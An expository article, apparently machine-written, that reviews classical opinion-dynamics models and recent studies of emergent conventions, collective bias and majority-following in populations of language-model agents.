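# Unplanned opinion shifts in large populations of AI agents

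## Models of opinion change and the question about AI agents

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change in response to the opinions of others, and how those changes add up across a group or society. It grew out of social psychology and mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s, and physicists, economists and computer scientists took it up later. Researchers usually build a small mathematical model of a population in which each member holds an opinion and follows a rule for revising it after seeing some of the others. They apply the rule many times to see where the population ends up. In *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sort the models by outcome. Some end in consensus, some in fragmentation into several coexisting groups, and others in polarization, where the population divides into two opposed camps with few members between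 them.

The populations in these models have nearly always represented people, but populations of language-model agents now exist too. A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written input, the prompt, after training on very large amounts of text. A language-model agent is a program that acts or posts on its own by repeatedly querying such a model. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) describes how these agents take part in online discussions and run accounts on platforms such as X. Developers also combine several agents to work on one task. In both settings, agents read one another's text because software copies what one agent has written into another's prompt. The second agent's reply may then be copied into the prompt of a third. Even a forum reply or a summary of someone else's report can pass between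 agents this way.

An agent's opinion here is the position it states when asked or expresses in its text. Models of opinion change work whether or not anything like belief lies behind that position.

### Emergent shifts, campaigns and built-in leanings

An emergent shift is a change in a population's opinions that comes from interaction and that no designer, operator or member intended. A planned influence campaign can look much the same from outside. If a government instructs ten thousand agents to praise a policy and the praise spreads, the government intended the shift, so it is not emergent. A built-in leaning, meaning an agent's preference for one option before or apart from social influence, can also be mistaken for a shift. Copies of one model share their training, so a million of them may give similar answers without having read each other's output.

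Suppose a thousand agents, questioned separately, choose option A over option B 55 percent of the time. They then spend a week answering one another's posts, after which 90 percent choose A. The 55 percent measures their built-in leaning. The rise to 90 percent may be an emergent shift, but to confirm that, one would want to compare them with another thousand agents that saw the same news that week but had no contact with one another. The built-in leaning may still matter a great deal, because a few points above an even split can determine the direction of the shift, while contact among the agents determines its size. Outsiders rarely have the baseline for a live platform, and intentions are even harder to establish.

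Simulations can separate the causes of opinion change more cleanly. Cau and colleagues had agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every part is replaced. Each agent held a position from 0 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement). The researchers built five networks that differed in homophily, the tendency to connect with those who hold similar opinions. They kept the debating procedure fixed, ran each configuration ten times and repeated the work with two language models. A difference between networks under one model therefore suggests an effect of the network, and a difference between models on one network suggests an effect of the model. Low homophily helped the agents converge, higher homophily could preserve separate opinions, and the two models revised their positions differently under comparable conditions. However, the design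 simplifies opinion change because an agent's reply determines only whether it accepts, rejects or ignores an argument. The simulation code then moves its opinion by exactly one point or leaves it unchanged, so the size of the step is the researchers' assumption, much as it would be in a classical model.

### Averaging, with and without an anchor

The oldest of the classical rules treats an opinion as a number, for instance between 0 and 1, and lets everyone average. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its best-known form in 1974. In 2002 Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, wrote it and its main successors in one notation:

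xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to one. If three agents with opinions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 weight everyone equally, including themselves, each computes (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5. They all agree after one round, and their opinions stay the same afterwards.

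Unequal weights mostly slow this down and move the meeting point. Hegselmann and Krause state that consensus follows from any starting opinions if every two agents give some weight to a common third, even if only indirectly, through chains of influence over several rounds. A group that contains two circles, each listening only to itself, will generally end with two separate agreements. The meeting point also need not lie in the middle. If the agent at 0.9 gives all its weight to itself while the other two go on averaging over all three, everyone ends at 0.9. An agent that holds one position whatever the others do is called a committed agent.

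Agents can also fail to reach agreement if they harden their positions quickly enough. In a two-agent example from the same article, the first agent never changes its opinion, and the second gives that opinion a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2. The weights shrink, but their sum is infinite, so the second agent's opinion converges to the first's. With weights of 1/t², the second agent's opinion moves only half the distance to the first's.

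Still, averaging ends in consensus under very broad conditions, and real communities often stay divided. The psychologist Robert Abelson, whom Hegselmann and Krause quote, wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps out of such mathematics. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging but let the conditions that had produced a person's first opinion go on acting. In the simplest version agent i gives a weight gᵢ to its own starting opinion in every round, and only the remainder to the group:

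xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

When every gᵢ is zero, the model reduces to DeGroot's rule. With gᵢ = 0.5 and equal weights, the three agents from the earlier example settle at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, closer together than they began but still apart. In a four-person example that Friedkin and Johnsen published later, the opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person listens to nobody, so plain averaging with the same weights would have brought all four to 75. For language-model agents, an obvious candidate for the anchor is a set of instructions that describes a persona or a position and that the software includes in the prompt at every step.

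### Listening only to those nearby

Bounded confidence models, which assume that people take in only opinions already close to their own, can also produce lasting division. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, an agent's new opinion is the equally weighted average of its current opinion and all others within a confidence limit ε of it.

With a limit of 0.3, the agents at 0.2 and 0.4 are close enough to count each other's opinions, and both move to 0.3. The agent at 0.9 is 0.5 away from the nearest opinion and stays where it is. The gap is then 0.6, so the split is permanent. With a limit of 0.6, the same three agents reach full agreement from the same starting opinions. The outer two are 0.7 apart and ignore each other at first, but both count the middle agent's opinion. After one round the opinions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.65, all within the limit of one another, and after the second round all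 three are at about 0.48.

*Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) describes a model in which agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold d, each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap, where μ is at most one half; otherwise neither moves. In simulations, high thresholds brought the whole population to a single average opinion, while low ones left several clusters. The number of clusters is at most roughly 1/(2d), so a threshold of 0.1 allows about five. Clusters form where opinions happen to be slightly denser at the start, because agents there find more partners close enough to move them. This raises the density further and empties the space between clusters. When agents on a square grid could interact only with their neighbours, a high threshold still produced one large consensus, but with isolated extremists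 scattered through it.

### Copying a neighbour

Averaging makes little sense for choices between two options, and the simplest alternative is imitation. In the voter model, which goes back to Holley and Liggett's *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model* (1975) and work by others, a random agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour, and the step repeats. The rule favours neither option, and it pulls agents toward the majority only in that they are more likely to encounter a common opinion.

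A finite, connected population eventually reaches consensus and stays there, because no other opinion is left to copy. Starnini and colleagues report that in a group where everyone can meet everyone, the probability that an opinion wins equals its starting share, so an opinion that 30 percent hold at the start wins in 30 percent of runs. Chance alone can overturn a majority among thousands of agents, but slowly, because the average time to consensus grows in proportion to the size of the group. If agents also occasionally change their minds at random, consensus is no longer final. Experiments with language models use two relatives of this copying model: the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to settle on a shared word, and the Curie-Weiss model, in which each agent tends to follow the majority of the whole group.

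### Waiting for others: thresholds and contagion

A single neighbour is often too little. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered decisions whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have already made them, with joining a riot as his main illustration. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before that person does. Let F(x) be the proportion of people with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) the proportion already acting at time t. Then

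r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops where the two sides are equal.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which is enough for the second to join, and the two of them are enough for the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds a stronger example. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, they are far more willing to riot than Granovetter's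 first crowd, whose average threshold is 49.5, but no riot starts because nobody will go first.

A cascade is a chain of adoptions in which each new adopter exposes others. How far it travels depends on the network as well as on the thresholds. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) drew a distinction between simple and complex contagions that much later work relies on. In a simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, contact with one source is enough. If one contact passes on a cold with probability P, then E contacts pass it on with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴱ, or about 65 percent for ten contacts at 10 percent each, even if all ten are with the same person. A complex contagion requires contact with two or more sources, so repeated exposure to a single source isn't enough. For example, hearing a strange story from three people who seem independent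 adds more to its credibility than hearing it ten times from the same friend. Besides credibility, Centola and Macy point to the way the drawbacks of joining shrink as others join, the legitimacy that early adopters lend, and the contagion of emotion in a crowd.

The distinction changes which networks help contagions spread. A few long ties between distant clusters greatly speed up a simple contagion. A single long tie can't spread a complex one, because it provides only one source, and replacing local ties with long ones can stop the spread altogether. But this result depends on strict thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) showed that when agents behave with some randomness, long ties speed up complex contagions too, so adding them is a better way to increase diffusion than connecting friends of friends.

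Ten accounts that run copies of one language model may look like ten independent sources to a reader, but their agreement provides little more evidence than a single answer would. Researchers should measure whether an agent reading those accounts discounts their agreement, rather than assume an answer.

### The response curve

Imitation and thresholds both fit a common description. A response curve gives the probability that an agent adopts an option, given what it sees others doing. In the voter model the curve is a straight line: an agent that copies a random neighbour ends up with A with probability 0.3 if 30 percent of its neighbours hold A. Granovetter's threshold is a step from 0 to 1. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the step with a smooth S-shaped curve,

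p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold in percent, L the percentage of the group already active, and m the steepness. With m = 0.2 and a threshold of 50, a person is active with probability 0.12 when 40 percent of the others are, 0.5 at 50 percent and 0.88 at 60 percent.

This small amount of noise removed most of the fragility in Granovetter's example. It made the group more predictable, even though each individual became less predictable. A gap in the thresholds no longer stopped the cascade permanently, because someone beyond the gap soon joined early by chance. Noise could also supply a first mover in a group that lacked one. Both effects were much stronger in larger groups. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the noisy version is the more natural starting point for them.

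The bend of the curve matters as much as the noise. Suppose that a share x of a large population holds A, and that an agent holding one option switches to the other with probability yᵅ, where y is the share that holds the other option. Agents then move to A at the rate (1 − x)xᵅ and away from it at the rate x(1 − x)ᵅ. Let 60 percent hold A:

| α | Flow toward A | Flow away from A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
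| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | the majority shrinks toward one half |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | only chance moves the group |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.096 | the majority grows |

This mean-field calculation replaces individual contacts with the population average, so it is exact only for very large, well-mixed groups. Even so, it shows that the outcome depends heavily on one exponent, α, whose value for people is unsettled. According to Starnini and colleagues, social impact theory puts α below 1, since each additional voice counts for less than the one before. Research on conformist transmission puts it above 1. A Bayesian analysis of experimental data favoured conformity, but the fit was barely distinguishable from a linear response. Researchers also disagree on whether people respond to the share or the absolute number of others who hold an opinion.

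### Outcomes without an author, and the evidence from people

None of these rules contains a goal for the group. Each agent responds to the few opinions it sees, and its response becomes part of what others see next. Small initial differences or chance early moves can therefore accumulate into a result that no agent preferred. This makes the models relevant to unplanned shifts, but it is easy to read too much into them. A model that generates polarization shows only that its mechanism is sufficient to produce it. Distance limits, mutual repulsion, and a habit of picking up arguments for the side one already favours can each produce two camps, and the final distribution of opinions may look alike in all three cases.

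Telling the mechanisms apart requires data on individuals, which came late and are still scarce. Friedkin and Johnsen wrote in 1990 that they knew of no programme of empirical work that had tested the implications of their basic model. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test either. Laboratory work since then has given mixed results. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette in which people most often kept their opinion, and what they did depended on the difference in confidence between two people rather than the distance between their opinions. This is evidence against bounded confidence, but an experiment on wealth redistribution supports it at least in part, since people who felt close to a peer moved toward that peer. Researchers looking for repulsion, where people move away from an opinion they dislike, have mostly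 found that people move toward it.

Data on whole societies are of limited help in testing these models. The voter model, though crude, can reproduce the spread of county-level vote shares in US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012, but this match does not show that voters copy their neighbours. European surveys often show opinion distributions with up to five peaks, which remain stable from year to year even while individuals change their answers, but modellers have made little use of these data. Surveys that follow the same people over time typically don't record whom those people talk to. Starnini and colleagues cite a field experiment that tested the mechanism more directly. Researchers used Twitter bots to control how many sources showed a user a new hashtag, and found that a threshold effect explained adoption better than independent exposures did.

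### Measuring the response of a language model

The main obstacle to studying people is that a researcher cannot put the same person in the same situation twice, because anyone who has answered once remembers the question and may want to seem consistent. With a language model, the researcher can open a fresh session, say that 60 of 100 colleagues chose A, record the answer, and repeat this a thousand times. If the true probability of choosing A is one half, a thousand independent answers estimate it with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the procedure with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 colleagues choosing A gives the whole response curve. The answers at an even split show the model's built-in leaning, provided the researcher also swaps the labels and the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

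A researcher can then replace the assumed curve with the measured one, calculate where the population should end up, and compare that with where the agents end up after interacting. If the two differ, some other assumption is wrong, perhaps that contacts are random or that agents do not remember earlier rounds.

Such a curve applies only to one version of one model, one question and one way of presenting the crowd. Cau and colleagues found substantial differences between their two models once agents learned how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. An agent that has argued for a position for several weeks, and has those arguments in its prompt, may also respond quite differently from a new copy that sees only a tally.

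## Agents paired at random: how groups settle on a shared word

The naming game models how a population comes to share a word when nobody is in charge of choosing it. In its simplest classical form, each agent keeps a list of words. Two agents meet at random, and one says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. After enough meetings, every agent uses the same word. Groups of people who played a version of the game in laboratories also arrived at shared names.

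*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaces these simple agents with language-model agents. The software draws two agents at random and sends each a prompt with the rules, the allowed words in random order, and a record of that agent's last five games. Each agent picks a word without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The software adds the result to both agents' memories and draws the next pair. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group or a change of partner. Agents never see how popular a word is overall, and they earn no points for agreement across the group.

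The researchers used groups of 24 agents, a choice of ten letters, and four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. At first the agents rarely chose the same letter, but then one letter took over. This happened by round 15 with every model except Llama 2, the oldest. A round contains as many pairings as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 games by then. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

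Some of this agreement may come from preferences that copies of one model share. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve smaller open models, ten of which formed conventions. At first, his agents all saw the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of the eight models he tested still converged in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They were still at least twice as fast as the classical model, and he attributes this speed to all copies preferring certain names. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every player in every game, so list position cannot explain their result, although shared preferences may have sped up convergence.

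Bin Tareaf also found that small changes to the prompt could determine whether a convention formed. Groups of Phi-3 agents formed one in 90 percent of runs when the agent's persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was written as a table.

### A preference that appears only with experience

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. If the letters were equivalent, each should have won about a tenth of the runs. In one case, the cause was clearly a built-in leaning. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most of them began with A, and the groups converged on A. But groups of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents also had favourites, even though the researchers found no significant leaning among the ten letters when they tested single agents.

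A simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, shows the effect more clearly. Single agents with empty memories chose M between 48.7 and 50.8 percent of the time, depending on the model, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In groups, M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weak evidence on its own, since 40 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. The Llama results clearly show collective bias, a population's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' built-in leanings would explain.

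Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through an agent's first three games. Agents used the same word again 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched words 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. In the second game, 48.7 percent of choices were M. That share was not statistically different from an even split, and a forecast based on it would have favored Q. In the third game, M's share rose to 56.3 percent.

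The difference came from agents with mixed experience. Suppose an agent has failed to match twice, once playing M against Q and once playing Q against M, so its memory contains each letter twice. It next chose M with probability 0.85 if it had played M first, and 0.55 if it had played Q first. If it had treated the letters alike, it would have chosen Q with probability 0.85 in the second case, but the probability was only 0.45. A response curve that depends only on the share of others holding an option cannot represent this effect of order, because the shares are the same in both cases.

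In a sense, the leaning was in the model all along, and the test with an empty memory was too narrow to find it. But to predict the outcome from single agents, a tester would need to check every possible memory and also know which memories the group will produce, which depends on the interaction. The bias also does not seem to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Ashery and colleagues gave the untuned version of Llama 3.1 a choice between two random strings, its preference for one of them rose from 50.6 percent at the start to 63 percent by the second game.

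### Leanings amplified, created and reversed

Because letters carry little meaning, the next study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), used eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. The researchers ran the game with four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Chinese Qwen series. For each model and word pair, they ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents and compared the winning word with the choices of a single agent with no history.

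Llama 3.1 agents provide an example of each way that groups' choices can differ from single agents' preferences. Given "American" and "Mexican", single agents leaned toward "Mexican", and groups settled on it more often than expected from that leaning alone. Given "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but groups favoured "African". Given "straight" and "gay", single agents preferred "straight", but groups settled on "gay".

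The classical naming game can reproduce a group exaggerating a fixed leaning that its agents already have, but it cannot create a preference or reverse one. Phi-4 came closest to the game's predictions, yet still departed strongly from them for five of the eleven word pairs. A result from one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. Single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups favoured "his".

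### Replacing live queries with stored probabilities

A group of 10,000 agents plays 10,000 games per round, and each game requires two answers. Querying a language model every time would be far too expensive, so Flint and colleagues collected the answers in advance. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a score for every token it could write next. The prompt fixes the place where the chosen word must appear. The researchers read off the scores of the two allowed words at that place and converted them into probabilities:

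P(i) = e^(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ/T)

Here wᵢ is the score of word i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The study uses T = 0.5, so a word that scores one point higher than its rival has a probability of 0.88.

For each possible memory, the researchers computed the probability of playing each word once and stored it. This is feasible because there are few possible memories. A game has four possible outcomes for an agent, which can play either word and see either word. A memory holds up to five games, so there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. During a simulation, an agent looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to draw a word at random.

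To check the shortcut, Flint and colleagues compared stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories of Phi-4. The two differed significantly for four memories at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. Group results also matched closely in the three combinations they tested both ways. The method relies on the model answering before it reasons, which the prompt required. Many current agents reason first, and these tests do not show whether their groups would favour the same words.

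### Larger groups and more certain outcomes

Group size turned out to matter a great deal. GPT-4o agents are neutral between "White" and "African" on their own. The share of runs in which the group settled on "African" rose with the number of agents:

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a very small group, chance largely decides which word gets ahead in the first few games, and that word soon fills everyone's memory. In a large group, early chance differences mostly cancel out, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their experience has time to add up. In the voter model, two equally popular words would each win half the runs at any group size. Time to consensus also grows more slowly here than in the voter model, increasing only with the logarithm of group size in the range where coordination begins to outweigh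 chance.

The outcome became certain with just two Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "short" and "tall", but QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed around 10,000 agents. Group size can also change the direction of the result. Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have missed it.

Flint and colleagues explain the certainty of large groups with a mean-field theory that tracks the agents' memories. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after playing an agent in state j. Then

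dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The double sum counts agents entering state k. Agents in states i and j meet in proportion to how common both states are, and some of those meetings produce memory k. The term −xₖ counts agents leaving state k, since every game rewrites an agent's memory. If the new memory is the same as the old one, the agent is subtracted by this term and added back by the sum. The equation no longer includes chance, so a given starting point always leads to the same outcome.

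The shares stop changing when everyone remembers only one word and keeps choosing it. Such a consensus is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For Llama 3.1, a consensus on "gay" recovers from a few deviations, but deviations from a consensus on "straight" grow until the group has left it. For GPT-4o, consensus on "White" and consensus on "African" are both stable. A large group that starts with empty memories nevertheless always reaches "African", because empty memories lie in the basin of attraction of "African", the set of conditions that lead the group to that word. A large group that had already agreed on "White" would stay with it, so for some word pairs the outcome depends on the group's history as well as its size.

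Large Llama 3.1 groups, however, never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". With "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable, and the group keeps using both.

All of this assumes that any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) applied the same stored probabilities to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the usual winner was the same on every network. In the other two, the network reversed the result. Among 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won every run when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Fixed neighbours also let Llama 3.1 groups agree on "old" or "young".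 This agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the connections before every game, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly. The population average alone does not account for either effect.

### How many committed agents it takes to overturn a word

Once a group has settled on a word, it usually keeps it. To test how firmly groups hold to a word, Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement and then introduced committed agents, which played the other word in every game. The group settled into a mixture of the two words unless the number of committed agents reached a threshold, at which point everyone switched. The table gives that threshold for groups that had agreed on M, the letter that tended to win, and for groups that had agreed on Q.

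| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people the tipping point was about 25 percent, and in theoretical models it falls between 10 and 40 percent. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human figure for both letters. The numbers are rough because each rests on ten runs (three for Llama 3). The 24-agent groups also had only 30 rounds to switch, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Bin Tareaf tested committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent on nine models that formed conventions. The smallest share that succeeded in at least half the runs was 20 percent for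 two models, 30 percent for two and 40 percent for three. For the other two, even 40 percent was not enough.

Passaro and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 agents and much longer runs. They called a word overturned if the group switched in at least half the runs, and placed the committed agents at random. These are the median shares across word pairs:

| Model | Against the favoured word, all can meet | Against the favoured word, four neighbours | Against the other word, all can meet | Against the other word, four neighbours |
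|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, a sparse network made either word easier to overturn, so a test in which any two agents can meet would overstate how robust their conventions are. But Llama 3.1's favoured word became harder to overturn. The position of the committed agents mattered even more than the number of neighbours. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a word was 2.6 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest connections.

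Committed agents can be placed deliberately as part of a campaign, but they can also arise by accident. A company might instruct its agents always to use a certain product name or category without meaning to influence anyone, and in the game those agents would have the same effect as agents placed on purpose.

### Rewards, words and remembered experiments

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may only be repeating what they learned from published research. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether they resembled anything in social science. Most models identified the game as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer correctly predicted that the whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the simulation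 code that discards other words after a match, which in their view makes convergence trivial.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models misunderstood the situation. When asked, every model they tested assumed it was facing a single opponent. Repeating the last successful word is sensible against one opponent, but in a population it can prevent agreement, because different pairs settle on different words. An agent also can't work out from knowing the game which of two equivalent words should win, or why it should abandon an established word when a minority pushes another.

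The reply is convincing on collective bias but less so on consensus itself, because a model that recognises a coordination game might well help to bring consensus about. The later study by Flint and colleagues weakens the objection about the discarding rule, since agents in their model forget only the oldest game in memory and groups still converge. The origin of a habit of coordinating matters little for deployed agents, as they would bring the same training with them. Leakage is a more serious problem for researchers who want to use such agents as substitutes for people.

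The reward is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to opinions. The agents earned points for matching, so their agreement is not evidence that they would conform without an incentive. Flint and colleagues made the reward and the penalty equal and found similar dynamics, but agents still earned points for matching. Other experiments have found evidence of conformity without any reward. In those experiments, agents see what the whole group has chosen, and group size can limit consensus. The reward does not explain which word won, however, because matching on either word earned the same points. Nobody running the simulations asked for "African" or "gay", and in the reversed cases the winner was not the word the agents preferred when alone.

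Choosing a word in this game is also very different from holding a view. An agent that plays "gay" is not expressing an opinion about gay people, and it has no facts or arguments to consider. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents added short justifications that their partners could read later. Groups again developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these grew stronger with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version. The results apply most directly to choices where agreement is useful and the options are about equally good, such as the names and categories that agents use when they work together. Even for those choices, the models studied all date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ too much from one another to assume that newer ones would favour the same words or tip at the same point.

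## Agents that see the whole group: following the majority

Agents in the naming game know only what their own partners chose. On a website, an agent may see much more of the group, such as a list of replies or a vote count. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied the extreme case, where each agent sees the current choice of every other agent. They posted a first version in 2024, and *Science Advances* published the final one in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

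Each simulation starts with the agents split evenly between two options. The software picks an agent at random, shows it the choices of all the others and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt calls the other agents its friends. The answer becomes the agent's new choice, and the process repeats. Agents have no memory of earlier rounds, don't see their own last choice and get no reward for agreeing. The options are the letters k and z, which the software swaps at random so that a preference for one letter cannot bias the outcome. Swapping didn't work for "yes" and "no" because the models preferred "yes" too strongly.

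For each model, the researchers ran 20 simulations with 50 agents, updating each agent ten times on average. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents became unanimous every time, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved clearly toward agreement but did not become unanimous before the simulations ended.

Agents can therefore converge without a reward, which the naming game could not show. However, the two letters are meaningless, so the list of friends is the only information in the prompt that could favour either one. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

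### The majority force

Let m be the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second. An even split gives m = 0, unanimity gives 1 or −1, and a 60–40 split gives 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin. If 60 percent of the others hold an option, the agent chooses it with probability 0.60 at β = 1, 0.69 at β = 2 and 0.83 at β = 4. This is the same smooth curve that Macy and Evtushenko put in place of Granovetter's thresholds, with every threshold at 50 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, since it tended to go against small majorities.

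The same formula appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the others. Heat disturbs the alignment, and β is the inverse of the temperature. The match doesn't explain how a language model arrives at an answer, but it lets researchers reuse a century of mathematics. Mean-field theory also fits this experiment unusually well, because every agent actually responds to the average of the whole group.

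On average, m changes at the rate tanh(βm) − m. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is about βm, so a small majority grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The growth stops where m = tanh(βm). Solving this equation gives the majority at which a very large group settles:

| β | Share of agents in the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 93% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

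Unanimity requires a larger β. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one only when β exceeds ½ ln N. The threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

De Marzo and colleagues distinguish three regimes on this basis. With β below 1, the group hovers around an even split. With β between 1 and ½ log N, a lasting majority forms, but the group becomes unanimous only through a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size. With β above ½ log N, the group soon becomes unanimous, in a time that grows only logarithmically with its size.

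### Size limits in older and newer models

For most models, β fell as the list of agents grew. It dropped below the threshold of ½ log N at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models with better scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, generally stayed above the threshold in larger groups.

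The researchers compared these limits with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. The comparison is loose. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents saw only a stream of simple choices. For shifts of opinion, the limit on unanimity matters less than the point where β passes 1, because a group that moves from an even split to 93 percent agreement has shifted a great deal even if it never becomes unanimous.

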